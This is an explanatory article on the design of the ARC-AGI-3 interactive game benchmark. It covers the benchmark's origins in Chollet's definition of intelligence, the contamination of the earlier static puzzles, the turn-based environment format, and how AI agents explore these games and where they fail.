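# The Design of the ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Game Environments

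## From static puzzles to games: the background to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games for testing how efficiently an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns something new without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that builds AI tests, released it on 25 March 2026. Each game, which the foundation calls an "environment", shows the player a grid of coloured cells. The player makes a move, sees what changes, and has to work out both the rules and how to win. An AI system earns a high score by winning in about as few moves as people need on their first try.

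ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Two earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of static puzzles in which the solver studies a few examples and constructs an answer. ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead, and the best AI models scored below 1% on them at launch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% by September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% under one test condition by December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

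### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The ARC-AGI series began with François Chollet's argument about what intelligence is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Chollet was working at Google at the time and later founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop. He objected to judging AI systems by how well they performed a fixed task such as chess, Go or a video game. Such comparisons measure skill, and developers can increase skill without making a system more intelligent. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or supply more training data.

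Chollet illustrates the second way with a lookup table. The table stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it uses the move from the most similar stored one. Since a video game can supply endless training data, the table will eventually play well, but it won't help with any other game. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

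Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks it has not met before. The name for this is skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, each task contributes the expected value of the following ratio to a system's intelligence:

> (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the learning phase covered. The full formula also weights each task by its value to people and averages over a defined range of tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and both start with 10 units of prior information. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 190. The denominators, priors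 plus experience, are 20 and 200, so the first system's score on that task is ten times as high, all else being equal.

Chollet offered this as a useful definition, not the only valid one, and granted that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. A test can partly avoid this problem by assuming only a few basic concepts and giving every solver the same few examples, which keeps the denominator small and similar for everyone. ARC-AGI-1 was Chollet's attempt at such a test. The weakness of this approach is that a test's author can limit what a puzzle requires but cannot easily find out what a machine has seen beforehand.

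### What an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle looks like

A puzzle typically opens with two to five demonstrations. Each demonstration is a pair of grids, an input and an output, and the same unstated rule turns each input into its output. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets another input grid and has to construct its output, including choosing the size of the grid.

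Here is a small invented puzzle, written in digits, as a language model would receive it. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
Demonstration 1
0 0 0 6        0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0   ->   6 6 0 0
3 0 0 0        6 0 0 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0

Demonstration 2
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 2 2 2   ->   0 4 4 4
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
4 0 0 0        0 0 0 0

Test
8 0 0 0
0 0 1 0   ->   ?
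0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0
```

The first demonstration fits several rules, such as one where every 3 turns into a 6 and every 6 disappears. That rule doesn't explain the second demonstration, where the grid changes even though it contains neither digit. A rule that fits both is that the larger shape takes on the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. In the answer, the three 1s therefore become 8s, and the 8 in the corner becomes a 0.

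A person can see this without training, but does need the idea that touching cells of the same colour form a single object. ARC puzzles assume only basic concepts such as this one, counting and simple geometry, and require no language or facts about the world. People devised the puzzles by hand and gave each its own logic, so solving one doesn't show how to solve the next. An attempt succeeds only if every cell is correct. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test grid, and the foundation now allows two.

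### Why the foundation made harder puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years, but it was vulnerable to brute-force program search from the start. The best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, used this method to solve 20% of the hidden puzzles. Such a program tries sequences of small grid operations, such as "rotate" or "recolour", until one reproduces the demonstrations. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) later reported that, across all the entries from that year, 49% of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one team. Enough computing power might therefore solve nearly half the test without much abstract reasoning. A likely reason, listed in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the research on these tests, is that most of the puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, which keeps the search short.

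Language models on their own did badly. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold, but the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34%. Progress came from systems that adapt during the test, either by searching for a solution or by adjusting their parameters to each puzzle's demonstrations. The winners of the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with such methods. Late that year, OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

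The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids, colours and demonstrations, but dropped every puzzle that the search programs of 2020 had solved from the evaluation sets. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles use a single transformation. The new ones often combine several interacting rules, or require a series of steps that each depend on the result of the last. In some, a detail such as the colour of an outline determines how a rule applies. Others contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the puzzle. The invented example would be more like an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle if it had five shapes and three single cells, and each shape took the colour of the nearest single cell, except for shapes with a hole, which stayed as they were.

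People slow down on such puzzles too. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues had given a lower figure for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes, so the tenfold ratio is approximate. They tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept a puzzle for evaluation only if at least two people could solve it. This standard did not require any one person to solve every puzzle, and the human panel averaged 60% in the results that ARC Prize (2025) published at the launch.

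ARC-AGI-2 was initially much harder for AI systems than ARC-AGI-1. A released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in the competition results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, and the best reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year before.

### How the static puzzles lost their value

Part of that rise reflects better reasoning, as the foundation has said repeatedly. The foundation also attributes part of it to overfitting. In the classic form, a model memorises its training examples and then fails on anything new. Both static tests had the usual protection, a hidden test set, which works because nobody can memorise answers they have never seen.

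Reasoning models weakened this protection because they can handle problems at some distance from their training data. They do not need to have seen the hidden puzzles if they have seen enough puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could arrange that:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically, which is easy because an output grid is either right or wrong.
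4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and start again.

The loop can run to millions of puzzles, enough that most hidden puzzles will resemble something in the training data and leave the model little to work out during the test. This is Chollet's lookup table again, with a much more capable system in place of the table. At least one team, NVIDIA's NVARC, has openly used a milder version of this method. It won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, relying heavily on synthetic puzzles, along with further training during the test.

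The method works best when the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, and the foundation had made sure that they did. It sorted the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public and hidden evaluation sets. It did this because ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles had turned out easier than its private ones, which made scores hard to compare. But developers can also use a public set that closely matches the hidden set to learn exactly what to generate.

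The best-known evidence on whether the companies that build the leading models did this comes from the foundation's check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. The prompt contained grids of digits but did not mention ARC or say which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still described a target as "Green (3)" and a pattern as "Magenta (6)", both of which match ARC's colour code. That code is arbitrary, so a model that knew the ten colours but not their order would guess both correctly about once in ninety tries.

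The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material. Chollet put the original puzzles online in 2019, so a model trained on large parts of the web could learn the colour code even if nobody at Google was targeting the test. In its analysis of that year's results, ARC Prize (2025) said it could not tell whether the overfitting was incidental or intentional. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also conceded in *ARC Prize 2025* that they could not say precisely how much it raised scores. The trace proves that the model was familiar with the format, but not that this familiarity produced the right answers.

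Familiarity with similar puzzles is enough to undermine a test of skill-acquisition efficiency. Chollet defines intelligence as a ratio with priors and experience in the denominator, but a score on a static puzzle measures neither. Equal scores therefore do not mean equal intelligence if one model has practised on a million similar puzzles and another on none.

### What a static puzzle leaves out

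New and stranger puzzles might have restored some of the lost value, but no improvement to the puzzles could address the foundation's second complaint. Its president, Greg Kamradt, explained the complaint in a 2025 talk, published by AI Engineer as *Measuring AGI Through Games No One Has Seen Before*. A static puzzle gives the solver all the necessary information at the start. Its designer has chosen demonstrations that determine the rule, and the solver never has to decide what to look at next or what to try.

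The solver of a static puzzle also knows the task, which is always to construct the output grid, even though the rule is hidden. The puzzle ends with the answer, so the solver can learn nothing from a wrong idea along the way except that a try failed. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page accordingly describes the first two tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", where fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, the web page for the preview version of the games, adds that only a test that unfolds over time can show how a player plans ahead, condenses a long history into something usable, and reconsiders after a mistake.

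If the invented puzzle were a game, the player would see no demonstrations, only a single grid with an L-shape and a lone cell of another colour. The player could click on cells or press a few keys, but wouldn't be told the goal. Clicking the lone cell might change the colour of the L. The player would then know one rule, but not whether recolouring the shape wins the game, opens a path to something else, or was a mistake. Finding out would take more moves, and every move counts against the score.

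In 2019, Chollet had already listed ARC's format among its weaknesses, calling it too "close-ended and binary", whereas real problem-solving often means forming a hypothesis, testing it and forming a better one. Chollet suggested letting solvers request new test inputs, propose outputs and receive feedback until they reliably got the answer right, then scoring them by how much feedback they had needed. ARC-AGI-3 works similarly, counting moves instead of rounds of feedback, but it also withholds the goal.

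The wider scope makes failures harder to diagnose, because the final score does not separate their possible causes. A model that fails a static puzzle probably did not find the rule, but one that fails in an environment may have explored badly, misjudged the goal, planned poorly, or lost track of what it had learned fifty moves earlier.

### The choice of games

Kamradt argued for using games as interactive tests because they combine complex rules with a limited scope and give the designer great freedom. A game also has a definite end, and people and machines can play it using the same moves. But AI researchers had already used games as tests for decades, and Chollet considered the results uninformative.

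The main example is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari video games on which many researchers tested their systems from 2013 on. Systems such as Agent57 and MuZero eventually played dozens of these games very well. The foundation's first objection is that there was no hidden test set. Researchers developed their systems on the same games they used for evaluation, so the lookup table would have scored well.

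A related objection is that everyone who built an Atari system knew the games and could build that knowledge into it, for instance by designing the system around what the games had in common. Some of the intelligence behind the score then belongs to the developer. In the talk on AI Engineer, Kamradt called this one of the biggest problems with the Atari period. Kamradt also criticised the games' frequent rewards, which guide players without requiring much discovery, and the incompatible scales researchers used to report their results.

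The foundation also objects that Atari tests ignored efficiency. Only the final skill counted, and a system could play for as long as its developers could pay for. This criticism is fairer to the famous results than to the field as a whole, since Chollet himself noted in 2019 that researchers were increasingly interested in how much data a system needed to learn Atari games and Minecraft.

Earlier attempts to fix game-based testing, such as CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, tested systems on levels they had not seen. Chollet thought this insufficient because developers knew the game itself, and because the programs that generated the levels were public, so anyone could produce unlimited practice material. He gave credit to the Animal-AI Olympics and the GVGAI competition for going further and evaluating systems on hidden tasks or games. Hidden games were therefore not new in 2026, but the foundation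 set out to add a direct comparison with people, who would enter the same unfamiliar games with no more explanation than the machines received.

In 2025, several companies' language models played Pokémon, a popular video game from the 1990s, in public demonstrations. Kamradt enjoyed them but saw little proof of general intelligence. Anthropic's Claude had been stuck in one place for three days and needed human help. The models' training data also contained a great deal about Pokémon, so nobody can tell how much of a model's progress came from learning during play and how much from memory.

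Kamradt countered by proposing a test in which an AI system beats 100 games that neither the system nor its developer has seen. The plan at the time was for about 120 games by early 2026. The foundation delivered 135 and keeps 110 of them hidden. At the launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) confirmed that players would get no instructions, rules or stated goal.

Developers can still train on imitations after the move to games, because they can generate lookalike environments as well as lookalike puzzles, although environments take more work. The foundation drew this lesson from ARC-AGI-2 and stopped matching the public and hidden material closely. Most of the hidden environments rely on mechanics, or rules of behaviour, that the public ones do not contain.

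### Timeline

- Early 2025: the foundation starts to develop ARC-AGI-3, around the time it releases ARC-AGI-2.
- 18 July 2025: it publishes a preview with three public environments and opens a competition for AI agents, which runs until 19 August and ends with a test on three hidden environments.
- 25 March 2026: it launches the full set in San Francisco, together with a new round of competitions worth over $2 million in prizes.
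- April 2026: it revises the scoring, which from then on uses the upper-median human player as the standard of comparison.

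## What an environment consists of, turn by turn

In every ARC-AGI-3 environment, the player submits one action at a time and gets back a new state of the grid, called a frame. A frame has 64 rows and 64 columns, and each cell has one of 16 colours.

A single action can return several frames. If an action makes an object slide or fall, the frames show the movement as a short animation, and the player can act again once it finishes. ARC Prize's documentation for *ARCEngine*, the software that runs the environments, gives a limit of 1,000 frames per action. Nothing changes between actions, however long the player thinks.

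### What the player can do

ARC Prize's developer documentation lists seven numbered actions and a reset:

- Actions 1 to 4 correspond to up, down, left and right.
- Action 5 is an extra key whose effect depends on the environment. It may select an object, for instance, or rotate it.
- Action 6 is a click on one cell, which the player specifies by its coordinates.
- Action 7 is Undo, which brings back the previous state.

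Each environment offers only some of the seven actions. One that offered all seven would give the player 4,102 possible moves per turn, nearly all of them clicks. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) counted the moves in the preview version and found four in the environment ls20, which uses only the arrow keys; 4,096 in environments that use only clicks; and 4,100 in those that combine the two.

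Each response also lists the actions currently available to the player. The foundation added this list and the Undo action after the 2025 preview because many users did not know which moves were valid and players wanted a way to step back. The list shows whether clicking is possible but not which cells respond to a click. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a review of the preview competition, reports that the winning agent began the environment vc33 with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing.

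According to *Memento 3* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes and revises its own rulebook, everything the player sends to the environment counts as an action, including clicks and resets. Reasoning, calculation and tool use inside the agent do not count. A player can therefore study a frame for as long as it likes, but has to use an action to test an idea.

### Levels, wins and restarts

An environment is a series of levels, and the design rules in *ARC-AGI-3* require at least six. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, counts 183 levels in the 25 public environments, or about seven each. When the player meets a level's win condition, the next level begins. The first level is an easy introduction. Later levels keep the earlier mechanics, add new ones and require the player to combine them.

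Along with the frames, players receive the number of levels completed and the number needed to win. Rudakov and colleagues point out that players get feedback on their progress only when they complete a level.

An environment can also end in defeat, for example when the player runs out of actions. It then accepts only a reset. A reset normally restarts the current level, and a second one straight afterwards restarts the whole environment, though the official competition allows only level restarts. According to the agent instructions in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), each attempt at a level starts from exactly the same state, but the level's action count keeps running after a reset, so actions from earlier attempts still affect the score. The player cannot go back to a level it has already solved.

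### A level as a formal system

*Memento 3* describes a level with six components:

- **States (S).** A state contains everything that determines what can happen next, whether or not the player can see it.
- **Actions (A).** These are the moves that the environment accepts.
- **Observations (O).** These are all the things that the environment can show the player, chiefly frames.
- **A transition rule (T).** If the environment is in state s and the player takes action a, the next state is T(s, a).
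- **An observation rule (ρ).** In state s, the player sees the frame ρ(s).
- **A win set (G).** The level ends when the environment reaches any state in G.

The transition rule is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The player never sees s directly and does not know T or G at the start. It has to learn enough about T and G from the frames to reach a winning state.

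*Tycho* (2026), which describes another agent for these environments, adds a component for animations. An animation belongs to the transition between two states because it can contain information that the final frame lacks. For example, if an object circles an obstacle before stopping, the final frame shows only where it stopped.

One example is a practice environment in the foundation's documentation, where coloured squares appear at random positions and the player has to click on them until none are left. The second level has four squares. The documentation is for an open-source toolkit that lets developers run environments on their own computers at more than 2,000 frames per second, edit them and build new ones.

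The state here consists of the remaining squares, with their positions, sizes and colours. The only action is a click. The transition rule removes the clicked square, or changes nothing if the click lands on the background. The win set contains every state with no squares. A developer can learn all this by reading the code. A player who sees a square vanish after the first click has learned part of the transition rule but still has to guess the win set, since the goal might just as well be to leave only squares of one colour.

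Even this simple environment can hide information from the player. The squares vary in size and the program does not prevent them from overlapping, so a small square can lie underneath a larger one. The engine also lets designers make solid objects invisible or use a camera that shows only part of a level. *Tycho* gives the example of a scrolling view in which two different places on a map can look identical. The foundation's own testing software also allows for hidden state, using both the frame and hidden variables to tell states apart.

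A deterministic environment may appear random to the player if the frame does not show its full state. Suppose that two states produce the same frame, but moving right succeeds in one and fails in the other. A player who looks only at the current frame will see the same move work one time and fail the next, and can tell the two states apart only by remembering what happened earlier. Rudakov and colleagues built an agent that identified each state by its frame, with the status bar masked, and they acknowledged that it would fail where the frame does not show everything.

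### A walk through ls20

The foundation gives its environments four-character codes and keeps their longer, informal names private, because a name might give away the goal. One of the public environments, ls20, is the standard example in the documentation. The description below reveals its rules.

The player moves a block around a map with walls and has to bring a symbol to an exit. The symbol must first match the one the exit requires, and the player changes it by moving the block onto a particular object. A gauge shows how many moves remain. A first-time player knows none of this and sees only coloured shapes and four available keys.

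A simplified run through the first level might go as follows. It combines the first move Banwait illustrates with the rules in *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on an agent that models such environments in code.

| What the player does | What changes in the frame | What the player can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "right" | A block shifts five cells to the right and a gauge gets shorter | The block is under the player's control, and moves are limited |
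| Presses "right" again | The block stays where it is | The shape next to it is probably a wall |
| Moves onto a small object | A symbol in another part of the screen changes | The object and the symbol are connected |
| Tries the exit while the symbols differ | The block does not get in | The exit has a condition, perhaps to do with the symbol |
| Changes the symbol until it matches, then returns | A new level appears | Matching the symbol and reaching the exit wins the level |

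*OPINE-World* expresses the first two moves as a transition rule. When the player moves right, a block at map position (2, 3) moves to (3, 3) if that space is free and stays at (2, 3) if a wall is there. The rule is trivial once the player knows which shapes are walls, but the frame does not label them.

The third move is harder to interpret because its effect appears far from the block, so a player who watches only the block will conclude that nothing happened. The last move is also ambiguous. The level might have ended because the symbols matched, or because the block reached the exit after a certain number of moves, and the player has to play the next level to find out which.

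Later levels extend these rules. Rudakov and colleagues describe the preview version, which had eight levels; the current version has seven. The second level introduced objects that refill the gauge, and in the third the symbol had to match in colour as well as shape. The blogger jyesawtellrickson, in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, lists rotation as another property that must match. In the final level, the player sees only the area around the block and has to remember the rest of the map.

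The first level also gives the player three lives. When the foundation drew a graph of all the states in this level, the same structure appeared three times, because standing on a certain square with three lives left is a different state from standing there with two, even if the map looks the same.

Other environments have no block to steer. In ft09, the player clicks on tiles to reproduce a pattern shown elsewhere on the screen, and in later levels one click changes several tiles together. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) uses ft09 to illustrate how much the controls can change between the first and last levels. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches a given height. The foundation calls this type "orchestration" because the player manages several objects at once.

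### Why the environments wait for the player

The designers chose turns over real time because they wanted to test reasoning, not reflexes or perception. In a real-time game, a model that needs a minute to choose a move would lose to a faster but less capable one, and the result would depend partly on hardware speed. Turns also give people and models a common unit of measurement, since a person's key press and a model's command each count as one action.

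The small set of controls serves the same purpose, since a player who has worked out what to do needs no dexterity to do it. Objects can still fall, bounce or chase the player, but only in response to an action, and they come to rest before the next action.

The format therefore eliminates reflexes from the test, but it may not eliminate perception, because people and models usually receive the frames in different forms.

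### A picture for people, numbers for models

People see each frame as a coloured picture, while a language model usually gets it as text containing 4,096 numbers. A cell and the one directly below it touch in the picture but are separated by 63 other numbers in the text, so the model has to work out which cells are neighbours before it can recognise a wall or a block.

Developers can avoid this by changing the harness, the software that passes frames to the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* gives images, grids of symbols, object summaries and lists of changes as alternatives. Each has drawbacks. A list of changed cells is short, but Banwait found that it can lead a model to miss connections between distant objects, such as the transforming object and the symbol in ls20.

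Banwait argues that perception, and not planning, is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. The evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20 in October 2026, with the same model and instructions but four forms of input:

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 200 to 300, without finishing the level |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of the terrain, gauges and colours | 12 |
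| The same, with the ability to write and run code | 6 |

Banwait puts the human baseline for this level at about ten actions. In the launch results, a preview version of the same model scored 0.40%, and the very large difference between the first two rows suggests that the format may have caused some of that failure. But Banwait acknowledges that this was a single trial on one introductory level. Also, only the first two rows compare a picture with numbers. The third gives the model a partly interpreted description, and the fourth adds a tool.

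A second test used a harder level of ls20. The model ran out of actions when given only screenshots, but finished in six actions when given a written briefing on the objects and mechanics. Banwait concludes that the model could plan well enough once it perceived the scene correctly. However, the briefing contained the rules that a player is supposed to discover, so the test does not distinguish a failure to perceive the scene from a failure to learn the rules.

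On the public environments, Banwait's complete agent scored 59.4% without an automatic description of each scene and 63.5% with one. Better perception helped, but far less than the tests on single levels would suggest.

*ARC-AGI-3* states that neither frame perception nor the interface format limits the leading models. As evidence, it notes that models can solve environments through the existing interface when given a suitable strategy. For example, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the environment tr87.

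This reply shows that the frames contain enough information and that a model can extract it, but the format could still hurt performance. The Duke harness lets the model run code on its record of earlier frames, so it changes how the model reads them as well as how it plans. A model that can eventually make sense of the numbers may still waste actions on the way, which lowers its score.

Some of the differences favour models. A model that receives exact numbers can compare two frames cell by cell and find a change that a person would miss. But people press arrow keys, which suggest a direction, while a model sends numbered commands and may not know that action 1 usually means "up". People and models therefore face slightly different challenges, even though the environment and rules are the same. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% under one test condition, so the remaining handicap, whatever its size,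 no longer keeps the strongest models from playing as efficiently as people.

### Static puzzles and environments compared

The grids look similar in all three generations of the test, but the solver's position is different in almost every other respect.

| | Static puzzle (ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2) | Environment (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Information given | All demonstrations and the test input at the start | One opening frame and a list of available actions; the player obtains the rest by acting |
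| Feedback | None while the solver works; each try is right or wrong | New frames after every action, and a new level after each win |
| Goal | Known: construct the output grid | Unknown: the player has to infer the win condition |
| Length | One output for each test input, with two tries | At least six levels, each of which can take dozens of actions |
| What counts as an answer | One grid, correct in every cell | Any sequence of actions that reaches a winning state, with a higher score for a shorter one |

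## Playing without instructions: exploring, modelling, finding the goal and planning

Before its first action, a model receives a short, fixed system prompt, which the harness sends along with the frames. The prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences cover procedure: the model should reply with the exact action it wants to take, the harness will carry out the last action in the reply, and the model will see its whole reply on the next turn.

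The model also gets the list of available actions and its progress through the levels, but not the rules or the win condition. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), models are also not told how the foundation will score them. A model that presses every key to see what happens is therefore following the prompt, even though the extra actions lower its score.

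ARC Prize gave the people in its controlled tests the same prompt and told them which actions were available. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that neither people nor models were told that this was an ARC test. In the 2025 preview, ARC Prize was slightly more explicit, telling people on the start screen that they had to play "to discover controls, rules, and goal".

A player without instructions still has a lot of information. It learns from the prompt that the environment can be won, so some reachable state must count as a win. If clicking is the only available action, the player knows it won't steer anything with the arrow keys. The frame also contains clues from the designer. In ft09, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* explains, small patterned tiles specify which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, though nothing marks these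 tiles as clues. The easy first level is meant to show the player the basic way of interacting with the environment.

### The four abilities

A player starts without knowing the transition rule or the win set. *ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that a player needs in this position: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

Exploration means acting to get information. In the last level of ls20, for example, the player has to use moves just to see the hidden parts of the map. Each of these moves counts against the player as much as a move towards the exit does. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper about an agent for these environments, therefore treats every action as a trade-off between probing and making progress.

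Modelling means turning observations into a world model, an account of the rules good enough to predict what an action will do. In the environment vc33, for example, the agent in *OPINE-World* wrote a rule in code that moved a marker from one reservoir to another. The rule failed when both reservoirs held a marker, because the environment swaps the two markers and the code moved only one. The agent traced the error to this case and worked out the correct rule.

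*Memento 3* describes how evidence should affect a player's beliefs about the rules. An observation eliminates every theory it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose a player gives three theories probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the next frame contradicts the first. The other two rise to 60% and 40%, which is still a ratio of three to two. If all three had predicted the frame, the player would have learned nothing about which is right.

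Goal-setting means identifying which future states are worth reaching. In sp80, the *OPINE-World* agent guessed that it had to fill three cups. It planned a sequence of actions and correctly predicted that all three would fill, but the level did not end. A gauge showed about 84 moves left, so the agent had not run out of time. It concluded that filling the cups was not the win condition. The agent had predicted the effects of its actions correctly while pursuing the wrong goal, so modelling and goal-setting can succeed or fail separately.

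Planning and execution mean finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, carrying it out, and changing course if something unexpected happens. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the game g50t, the player can "rewind", which creates a ghost that repeats the path the player has just taken. Ghosts can hold switches open, so the player has to choose a first path that will be useful during a later one. The later levels require several ghosts at once.

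ARC Prize has also divided these abilities in other ways. In 2025, it listed learning on the fly, acquiring goals, exploration and memory. The current list has no separate entry for memory, although to model an environment or follow a long plan, a player must remember what has happened.

### Inferring a goal and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the best-known Atari systems, makes a system more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward, so it needs rewards to learn from. In an ARC-AGI-3 environment, the only reward comes from completing a level, and a player receives it only after finding a way to win that level.

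The two best agents in the 2025 preview competition dealt with this problem without working out what a level required. StochasticGoose, the winner, learned to predict which actions would change the frame and preferred those. Blind Squirrel, which came second, built a map of the states it had visited. Each time it completed a level, it labelled those states by their distance from the win and trained a small neural network to prefer actions that led closer to a win. StochasticGoose completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. According to *Workspace Optimization*, people need a few hundred actions for an entire environment.

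A player who infers goals can start working toward one before receiving any reward. Cups suggest that the goal is to fill them, and a symbol beside an exit suggests that the goal is to match it. The player then acts on the guess and checks it against the result. In the game sp80, the agent had predicted a reward, so it learned something when none came. A system that only repeats rewarded actions would have had nothing to learn from at that point.

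The environments test whether the player can infer the designer's goal. The prompt tells the player to win, and the designer has already decided what counts as winning, so the player does not choose between goals of its own. *ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting more ambitiously, as choosing a target based on the player's "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment.

### One score for four abilities

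The score counts every action equally, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan. For human players, the foundation can partly separate the two. It estimates the fewest actions that someone who already understands a level would need to complete it, and subtracts this from the fewest that any first-time player used. If the figures were 20 and 32, about 12 actions would have gone into exploring and learning. The method works only for completed levels, and the difference also includes any actions the first-time player wasted through poor planning.

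Another approach is to test the same model with and without telling it the rules. A model that fails even when told the rules has a problem with planning or execution, while one that succeeds only when told them has trouble discovering them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based games, includes this comparison.

For *DiG-bench*, researchers also rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 environments with short strings of text in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored below 1% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, completed every level of all five without knowing the rules beforehand. The model could therefore explore, find goals and plan when it did not have to read a grid. But the text versions are not exact copies, because some of the logic in ARC-AGI-3 is spatial, and removing that logic may also have made the rules easier to discover.

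*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, describes the same difficulty in other tests. One of them, LIBERO-Plus, removes the instruction or replaces the target to check whether a robot's success depends on the goal it was given. An equivalent test for ARC-AGI-3 would reveal either the win condition or the controls, but not both.

Banwait tried to work out from a finished run where an agent had lost its points. The agent fell 40.6 points short of a perfect score on the public environments:

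| Where the agent lost points | Points |
|---|---|
| Extra actions on levels it completed | 11.3 |
| Levels on which it got stuck | 9.2 |
| Later levels it never reached as a result | 20.1 |

Levels the agent did not complete therefore accounted for 72% of the points it missed. Banwait read the agent's records to find out why it got stuck, which cannot be determined from the score. The agent rewrote its stated goal a median of eight times on the levels where it stalled, compared with once on the levels it completed. In vc33, it declared the environment unsolvable after 739 actions and then took another 1,240.

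Banwait again attributes the failure to perception rather than planning. The number of rewritten goals is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that is stuck for hundreds of actions has more time to rewrite its goal. The rewriting may therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

### The failures of spring 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation records every test run, along with any reasoning the model writes down. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which it published on 1 May 2026, examines 160 of these replays. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%.

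The staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public environment. They then used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and find where the reasoning went wrong. They looked for patterns across environments and between the two models, and a person checked the findings by hand. They found three common types of failure.

In the first and most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not what the effect was for. In cd82, the player has to turn and dip a container to recreate a picture in the top left corner. Opus had noted by step 4 that action 3 turns the container, and by step 6 that action 5 pours or dips paint. It never combined the two and scored 0%. The foundation describes this as a failure of modelling. But Opus had also missed the purpose of the picture, so it might equally count as a failure to find the goal, and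 the four abilities are hard to separate even when the model's reasoning is available.

In the second type, a model mistook an environment for a game it knew from its training data. GPT-5.5 compared ls20 to Breakout, an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's suggestion that there were "bricks at the top and a paddle" and that the central object might be the ball. ls20 has no ball, and GPT-5.5 scored 0% on it. According to *Workspace Optimization*, such an error can grow because a model that starts with the wrong idea chooses its actions based on that idea and then uses it to interpret the results.

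The third type was a win from which the model learned the wrong lesson. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported the active character. The environment is actually about matching shapes and pushing. Opus could win the first level despite this mistake because the level was simple, but it could not win the second that way. By then it had come to think it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

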